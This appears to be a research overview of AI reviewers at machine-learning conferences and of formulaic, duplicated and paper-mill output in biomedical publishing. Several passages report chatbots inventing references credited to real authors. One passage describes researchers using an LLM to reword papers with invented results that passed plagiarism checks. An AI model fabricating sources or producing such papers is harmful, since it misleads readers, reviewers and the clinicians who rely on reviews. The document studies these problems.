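The system did worst on significance, and the most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a similar test with 1,164 planted contradictions and asked people to read 50 of them. The readers found that 34 percent did not fit the surrounding sentences, which could make them easier to detect.

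### How consistent are AI reviewers?

If AI reviews included scores, a paper's chances might depend on luck. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, published in October 2026. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, they had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, repeated its score for only 56.5 percent of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30 percent.

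This test is strict, because one different score in ten runs counts as a failure. If a model gives its usual score with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent, all ten runs give that score with probability q¹⁰. This equals 0.565 when q is about 0.94, so GPT-6 Sol may have given its usual score about 94 percent of the time. All ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5 to 100 percent of the papers, depending on the model.

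Voss considers it a basic failure if a reviewer's score for the same paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week. Human reviewing would fail that standard too. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23 percent of them. Since the acceptance rate was 22.7 percent, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Accepting papers at random would have produced disagreement on 35 percent of submissions. An experiment in 2014 found a similar level of disagreement between committees.

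However, the Auckland study compared a model with itself, while NeurIPS compared different groups of people. A model can also repeat its scores easily if it gives almost every paper the same one, as GPT-4o did at ICLR. A fairer comparison with the NeurIPS committees would test whether different models agree with each other, and AI reviewers look much less consistent by that measure.

For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference made its decisions. In a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82 percent of submissions worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated only 12 percent of the same submissions worth accepting. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. Two versions of Gemini differed by about as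 much. Telling the models that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted did not narrow the gap between the two Opus versions.

Many models accept far too many papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three of six AI reviewers rated at least 96 percent of 150 papers a weak accept or better, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4 percent of valid submissions. Verma found that four older OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference, which had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. That second comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of the conference's submissions.

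Models agree more on which papers are stronger than on how many to accept. When Guo asked the two Opus versions to rank 57 papers by quality, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Human reviewers agree much less. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, one reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two.

Guo also compared the models with individual reviewers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two reviewers, while a third reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.23. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 0.42. Some of those reviewers probably used LLMs, so part of the agreement may be between LLMs. Guo planned to test the rankings against ICLR's decisions on 16 December 2026.

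A model that ranks papers well on average can still fail on the best ones. Guo gave two GPT models papers that had won awards at leading conferences and that the models did not recognise. In 34 of 40 reviews, the models gave the paper a reject-side score of 1 or 2 out of 4, and they ranked these papers no higher than ordinary submissions.

### More capacity, but shared blind spots

The strongest argument for AI reviewing is that its capacity can grow with the number of submissions. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) describes a "review death spiral" in which overloaded reviewers make less reliable decisions, so people who write sloppy papers have a better chance of being accepted by luck and submit more of them. Conferences cannot recruit experienced reviewers fast enough to stop this, but they can buy more computing time. At AAAI's cost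 per review, an AI review for each of the 55,972 submissions reported for ICLR 2027 would cost less than $56,000 in total.

AI reviews save people time only if they replace some human reviews. Jayaram and colleagues discuss letting AI write two of a paper's four reviews, with a human area chair making the decision. ICLR 2027 would then need about 112,000 human reviews instead of 224,000. But no conference has compared papers reviewed this way with papers that had four human reviewers, so nobody knows what would be lost.

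One likely loss is variety. If a conference uses the same system for every paper, the kinds of error that system tends to miss will get through repeatedly. The AAAI system missed 36 percent of the planted flaws. If a second reviewer also missed 36 percent, but independently, the two would together miss only 13 percent. Running the same system again would probably help much less.

Using several systems could reduce this problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The correlation between the errors caught by any two reviewers was between 0.2 and 0.54, so the errors they missed overlapped only in part.

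Original work may suffer most. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an AI referee that accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer to a question, and accepts a dissenting paper with probability r. Suppose that the AI's answer is wrong and that people write 100 papers without AI, 80 of them correct. The AI accepts the 20 wrong papers because they agree with it. If r is 0.2, it accepts only 16 of the correct ones, and most of the published papers are wrong. In general, if a share q of the original papers is correct, the correct answer wins a majority only when

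r > (1 − q)/q

which here means r above 0.25.

The crucial assumption is that a correct dissenting paper is no more likely to persuade the AI than a mistaken one. This is too pessimistic for proofs, which current models can often check step by step. It is more realistic for papers that propose a new way of looking at a problem, since they may contain nothing to verify.

AI scores would also give authors a reason to tailor their writing to AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found that rewording a paper with an LLM can raise its scores from AI reviewers without improving the science. Human reviewers also respond to good prose, but authors cannot test a draft on the people who will review it.

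Finally, someone has to be accountable for a rejection. A human reviewer can defend a criticism when the authors reply, withdraw it if it was wrong, and be removed from the reviewer pool for careless work. With an AI reviewer, the organisers are responsible instead. They would find it hard to explain to an author why this autumn's model did not recommend a paper that last spring's model would have recommended.

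### What conferences could hand over

The evidence for using AI in review is strongest for finding errors, as long as a person checks what the AI finds. PAT and the AAAI system both found many technical flaws, and volunteer reviewers often lack the time to check every proof or table. Running these checks before submission makes sense because authors can still correct their mistakes and false alarms cannot get their papers rejected. Giving area chairs an AI review without a score also seems safe, though they would have to read it critically. AI can also help reviewers make vague comments more specific.

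For now, people should judge whether a paper is important and make the final decision. A fixed cutoff on AI scores would be a particularly bad idea, because the next version of the model could accept several times as many papers or far fewer. In *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) likewise favour uses that keep human expertise at the centre over having LLMs write the reviews.

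Whether to use AI for early rejection is harder to decide. Conferences badly need a way to find the weakest submissions with little effort, and AI rankings may already agree with reviewers about as well as another reviewer does. An area chair could use such a ranking to decide which papers to look at first, and reject only those that they also judge to be weak. But a model that ranks award-winning papers in the middle could wrongly rank an unusual paper by an unknown author near the bottom, so a conference should first test each new version of the model on its own recent decisions.

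## How far has the problem spread in biomedical publishing?

By one estimate, LLMs now help write most biomedical abstracts. The number of papers that use any of nine large health datasets has tripled since 2022, and many of these papers only test whether one measurement is associated with one disease. An author can produce such a study in hours and repeat the process almost indefinitely. Fraud is a separate problem, and businesses were selling scientific papers long before ChatGPT.

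Soon after the Financial Times wrote about AI conferences, others made the same complaint about science in general. *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop*, an essay in American Scientist's March–April 2026 issue, claims that AI is flooding research with partly or wholly false text, figures and citations, and is turning dishonesty from individual misdeeds into an industrial pipeline. In medicine, the evidence for the first claim is strongest for citations. The second claim needs qualifying because the pipeline existed before AI.

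### How many biomedical abstracts involve an LLM?

Kobak's group published the final version of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* in Science Advances in July 2025. It covers 15.1 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The group measured how much more often than expected the abstracts used words that LLMs favour, and concluded that at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers, had been processed with LLMs. This minimum varied widely between groups of papers.

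| Abstracts from 2024 | Minimum share with LLM use (%) |
|---|---|
| All of PubMed | 13.5 |
| United Kingdom, Australia | About 5 |
| China, South Korea, Taiwan | About 20 |
| Nature, Science and Cell | 7 |
| Frontiers journals | 20 |
| MDPI journals | 21 |
| Computation papers from China | 41 |

The table may exaggerate the real differences. Native English speakers may use LLMs as often as others but delete more of the showy words. Selective journals also take longer to publish, so more of their 2024 papers were written before LLMs became common. Kobak's group suspects that the true share everywhere is closer to the highest figures.

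Holzwarth and colleagues later estimated 68 percent for December 2025, which supports that suspicion, though part of the rise comes from their improved method. When LLM use is this common, it is weak evidence that a particular medical paper is careless or dishonest.

### How to make a paper from a health survey

The clearest examples of mass-produced papers use data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews, examines and takes blood from about 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages fetch and arrange it.

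An author who wants a quick paper picks one variable, such as the level of vitamin D in the blood, and one condition, such as depression. A standard regression estimates whether people with less vitamin D are more often depressed, after adjusting for things like age, sex and smoking. If the p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance when none exists, is below 0.05, the author has a result. If it isn't, the author can try other survey years, look only at women, or replace vitamin D with something else. An LLM can write the analysis code and the text around the results table. For the next paper, the author changes the variable or the disease and keeps everything else.

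Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups build a matrix of variables and search it for significant correlations, with no hypothesis. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such papers, which found 341 NHANES studies in 147 journals that linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search was deliberately narrow, and the researchers think the real total could be in the thousands.

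LLMs cannot have started this rise, because authors must have written nearly all of the 33 papers from 2022 before ChatGPT came out, and 33 was already eight times the earlier average. Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI text. They infer that AI played a role from the timing and from how well the work suits automation. LLMs probably sped up an existing method of producing papers and let more people use it.

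### Why so many of the findings may be false

Suppose researchers test 100 variables for a link with depression, and 10 of them really have one. If each test detects a real link 80 percent of the time, the researchers will find 8 of the 10. They will also get a p-value below 0.05 for about 5 percent of the other 90, or 4.5 variables. More than a third of their "significant" findings would then be false, although every calculation was correct.

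Trying several versions of each test makes this worse. With three independent attempts per variable, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5 to 14 percent, and more than half of the findings would be false. The real effect is smaller because different slices of one survey overlap, so the attempts aren't independent. But authors do choose which years to analyze. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, and only 4 used all the available survey years. Two of the 14 linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, when both could have used 1999 to 2020.

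The statistical argument is much older than LLMs. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully beforehand. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims were more common than many people thought, but called the proof that most findings are false partly circular. So the NHANES papers deserve suspicion, but theory alone is not enough to determine what share of them is wrong.

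Suchak and colleagues tried to find out for depression, the most popular condition in their collection, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link to a different factor or a different version of one, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that satisfies

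p ≤ (k/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

That result and all those before it count as significant. With 28 papers, the sum is about 3.93. The 13th p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The 15th was 0.008, just above its limit of 0.0068, and the others after the 13th exceeded their limits by more. Thirteen of the 28 associations therefore remained significant.

The count of 13 depends heavily on the choice of correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction leaves out the sum and would have kept all 28, because every p-value was already below 0.05. It would keep only the same 13 if researchers had tested about 94 to 325 variables and published only these 28. That many tests is plausible because the survey has over 700 variables, but nobody recorded the failed ones.

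The correction for multiple tests can't show that an association is false or that it is useful. The link between vitamin D and depression was among the 15 that failed. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more careful analysis of NHANES found that this link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The correction would have missed this problem if the p-value had been smaller. Three papers report the simple association and have about 30 citations in total, while the careful analysis has 2.

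### The same study, six times

Maupin and colleagues also looked for NHANES papers that repeated one another, linking the same factor to the same condition with at most small changes in the years or ages covered. They found 411 published between January 2021 and July 2025. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Six papers in a single year linked kidney disease to the same score for diet and lifestyle. In 67 cases, the journal had already published a paper on the same factor and condition.

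Many of these authors submitted their papers at nearly the same time, so some may not have known about the others. Other authors submitted theirs after an earlier version was in print.

Three of the researchers tested whether an LLM could be used to produce such duplicates deliberately. Each had an LLM reword existing papers. They changed the years supposedly studied and altered the numbers to match, so the results were invented. Each manuscript took about two hours. The plagiarism checker iThenticate found that 14 to 26 percent of the text matched earlier work, with no more than 5 percent from any one source. Under the publisher guidance the researchers followed, that was too little overlap to cause concern.

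Three manuscripts show that this is possible, but not that anyone is doing it on a large scale. They also contained errors, so a careful reviewer might have stopped them. But a plagiarism checker compares wording, which an LLM can easily change.

Duplicates can mislead people who combine studies. If a meta-analysis treated six analyses of the same participants as independent, it would report a margin of error about 2.4 times too small (the square root of six). A doubtful association could then look well established.

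### Other open datasets

In May 2026, Matt Spick of the University of Surrey, who had worked on both NHANES studies, reported a wider search with Onoja and colleagues in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*. They counted the papers that mentioned each of 36 health datasets, forecast the 2025 counts from the trends up to 2022, and looked for datasets whose actual counts were far higher than forecast.

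Nine of the datasets had crossed the threshold, when perhaps one would have by chance alone. Those nine were the basis for 23,005 papers in 2025, compared with 7,655 in 2022 and about 11,400 expected from the trend. The number of papers mentioning genomics, which the researchers used as a control, grew by only 40 percent.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
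| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health records | 17.4 |
| TriNetX | Patient records from hospitals | 8.0 |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects | 5.6 |
| FinnGen | Genes and health in Finland | 5.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2 |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 |
| UK Biobank | Genes and health in Britain | 2.3 |
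| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3 |

Titles also became more alike. The share of CDC WONDER papers with the word "trends" in the title rose from a fifth in 2022 to more than two thirds in 2025. Authors in China accounted for the largest increase in papers overall. But the growth in TriNetX papers came mostly from the United States, often from medical schools, and the growth in CDC WONDER papers was concentrated in Pakistan, which went from 1 paper to 553. Pressure to publish seems a better explanation than anything particular to one country.

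The 11,577 papers above the trend are not necessarily bad, since researchers also had good reasons to write more. UK Biobank, for instance, released new data during this period. Spick and colleagues read titles rather than whole papers, and acknowledge that they cannot tell organised mass production from many individuals working separately with LLMs.

The side-effect reports in FAERS show most clearly how such papers go wrong. FAERS is a US database of 31.8 million records submitted voluntarily by doctors, patients and others. A typical study compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others. If 2 percent of the reports on a drug mention insomnia, against 0.5 percent for other drugs, the ratio is 4. A high ratio can be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure risk, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without any trouble.

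FAERS studies can be valuable when done well. One linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and later research led to a change in the drug's label. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) contrasts that study with a recent paper that reported pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil. Doctors prescribe sildenafil to treat that condition, so the two naturally appear together. Researchers published around 100 FAERS studies in 2021 and 600 in 2024. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital who has analysed them, said that many have no research question.

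### Paper mills are older than LLMs

Khouri also said that these papers are useless but probably "not fake". Paper mills are businesses that sell papers or places on an author list, so their customers commit fraud whether or not the data are real. A year before ChatGPT was released, Abalkina (2021) studied a mill based in Russia in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*. Mills already offered to write a manuscript, find co-authors, submit the paper and handle the revisions, often while posing as editing or translation services.

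A study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in August 2025 estimated the growth of paper mills' output from experts' lists of suspected mill papers. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025), by the study's lead author, reports that the yearly number of suspected mill papers was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every three to four years and scientific papers as a whole every 15. At those rates, suspected mill papers would multiply by 16 over six years, and retractions by three or four.

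The lists are biased towards the fields where people have looked hardest, and they are incomplete. The New York Times (2025) reports that Richardson's team thinks there may be 100 times as many mill papers as anyone has identified. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) reports that journals had retracted 28.7 percent of the suspected papers published up to 2020. If the team's estimate is right and none of the unidentified papers have been retracted, journals have retracted about 0.3 percent of all mill papers.

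Much of this business depends more on people than on writing, and an LLM doesn't help find a cooperative editor. At the journal PLOS One, a group of 45 editors handled 1.3 percent of all articles but 30.2 percent of those later retracted. An Indian broker kept a list of journals in which it guaranteed publication, and added new ones as databases dropped old ones.

LLMs lower the cost of producing fraudulent papers. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter about the PNAS study, argues that the cost of producing one more is falling towards zero while the cost of reviewing it stays high. LLMs also remove some of the clues to fraud. Paper mills used to disguise copied text with software that replaced words with odd synonyms, and investigators searched for these "tortured phrases". Spick and colleagues note that the formulaic papers seldom contain them. Because these papers use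 genuine public data, there are also no faked images to find.

LLMs could even take business away from paper mills, since a hospital doctor who needs a publication for a promotion may be able to generate a paper instead of buying one. Low-quality AI-generated papers would then replace some of the fraudulent ones, and editors would still have just as much to read.

### Fabricated references and mass-produced letters

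References are easier to check than results, and in May 2026 the Lancet published the first audit of them across biomedicine. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, scanned 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They compared 97.1 million references with the records those references claimed to match, and searched four databases for any that did not fit. They found 4,046 references to works that do not exist, in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, which seems to be a slip.)

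| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The latest figure is 0.36 percent, well below the 1.1 percent that GPTZero confirmed at NeurIPS, but the audit probably missed many cases. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23 percent of references. An invented work has no number of its own, so many fabrications may be among those excluded. They also did not measure how many fabrications their software missed. About 9 percent of the references it did flag were false alarms.

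Practical Neurology points out that the audit could not establish the cause. The sharp rise from mid-2024 is consistent with LLM use, since papers written with ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers around then. Current chatbots still invent sources. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested three of them and found that 28.3 percent of the 300 references they supplied on neurological intensive care did not exist.

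Most affected papers had only one or two bad references, which may be carelessness, but the worst cases are harder to excuse. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgical paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were false, each fitted to the topic and credited to real urologists. The rate of fake references was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because doctors often read a review instead of the original studies. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues for treating invented citations as possible misconduct where they serve as data, as they might in a literature review.

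Medical journals have also had a surge of letters commenting on recent papers. A letter is short, needs no data and still counts as a publication. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* cites an analysis that found a 376 percent rise in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any. Some wrote letters in fields as far apart as tropical medicine and neurosurgery, and editors received nearly identical critiques within days of a paper's publication. Few people have expertise in such different fields, so LLM use is a likely explanation, though the count does not identify AI text.

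### What publishers have done

Several publishers have decided that judging these papers one at a time takes too long. In 2024, the journal Expert Opinion on Drug Safety published 174 FAERS studies, nearly 60 percent of its papers, even though it rejected over 80 percent of such submissions. In July 2025 it stopped accepting uninvited FAERS studies. Since May 2025, Frontiers has required authors who use public health datasets to confirm their findings with independent data. Frontiers' pharmacology journal has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and published 9 since it updated its guidelines, according to Retraction Watch.

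Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers also no longer consider papers based only on NHANES without further research. Like arXiv's restriction on review articles, these rules don't depend on detecting AI, and an editor can apply them in minutes.

Bans can also stop good work. Khouri estimated that 60 to 70 percent of label changes for drugs already on sale come from databases like FAERS. Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University, whose papers the Retraction Watch article mentions, argued in a comment under it for stricter review instead of a halt. Requiring confirmation in a second dataset seems better than a ban, because it would usually screen out chance findings and often let real ones through.

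Other journals ask for explanations. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such papers must report, and *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) gives similar guidance for PLOS Medicine. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that an LLM can write the explanations too.

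Spick and colleagues would go further and restrict access to some datasets, with researchers registering their analysis in advance. This could do considerable harm, because open data let outsiders check results. In *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) describe the problem as circular, because the openness that guards against fraud also supplies the material for mass-produced papers. Controlled access may not be enough either. CHARLS, MIMIC and TriNetX already require an application, credentials or a licence, yet the number of papers using them has more than doubled.

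Nobody has shown that any of these measures reduces the total. Maupin and colleagues suspect that the new rules may have sent weak papers to other journals. The pressure on journals still seems to be growing. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that submissions through ScholarOne, a system used by journals in many fields, were 33 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Editors now reject 2.49 manuscripts without review for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022.

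### How medicine differs from AI conferences

A bad paper about a drug can affect patients, while a bad paper at NeurIPS mostly wastes other researchers' time. Khouri said that people stop taking their medicines after published safety warnings, and that such papers can influence what doctors prescribe. Some of the false references found in the Lancet audit already appear in systematic reviews that inform care, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. None of these sources documents a patient harmed by an AI-generated paper, but such harm would be hard to trace to a single article.

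Biomedical journals also have different financial incentives from conferences. Many charge authors a fee for each paper they publish, so they earn more by accepting more papers. Conferences earn money from attendance, but they have a limited programme to fill. Publishers don't always follow the incentive to accept more. Frontiers gave up the fees on hundreds of FAERS papers, though it had also published 29 percent of the redundant NHANES papers that Maupin and colleagues found.

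Publishers have been slow to correct the record. When the Lancet audit ended, they had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references. ICLR, by contrast, desk-rejected every submission in which it confirmed a fabricated reference, though stopping papers before publication is easier. Retraction is poorly suited to formulaic papers, because journals use it mainly for misconduct and serious error, and a pointless association between two real measurements may involve neither. By September 2025, journals had retracted only two FAERS papers, one because it listed a co-author without his consent and the other in a clean-up of suspected paper-mill articles.

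### How many of the papers are false?

No study so far shows how far the problem has spread. Much of the LLM help found in 68 percent of abstracts was language polishing. The 11,577 papers above the trend include sound ones, and the 13 of 28 associations that survived correction come from a single condition and one choice of method. The number of papers from paper mills is only a guess.

PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so even if every paper above the trend were false, they would make up less than 1 percent of the biomedical literature. They would be an even smaller share of the papers written with an LLM's help, if the estimate for late 2025 is roughly right. But false papers aren't spread evenly. In a small field, such as the side effects of one drug, a dozen of them could outnumber the careful studies, as already happened with vitamin D and depression.
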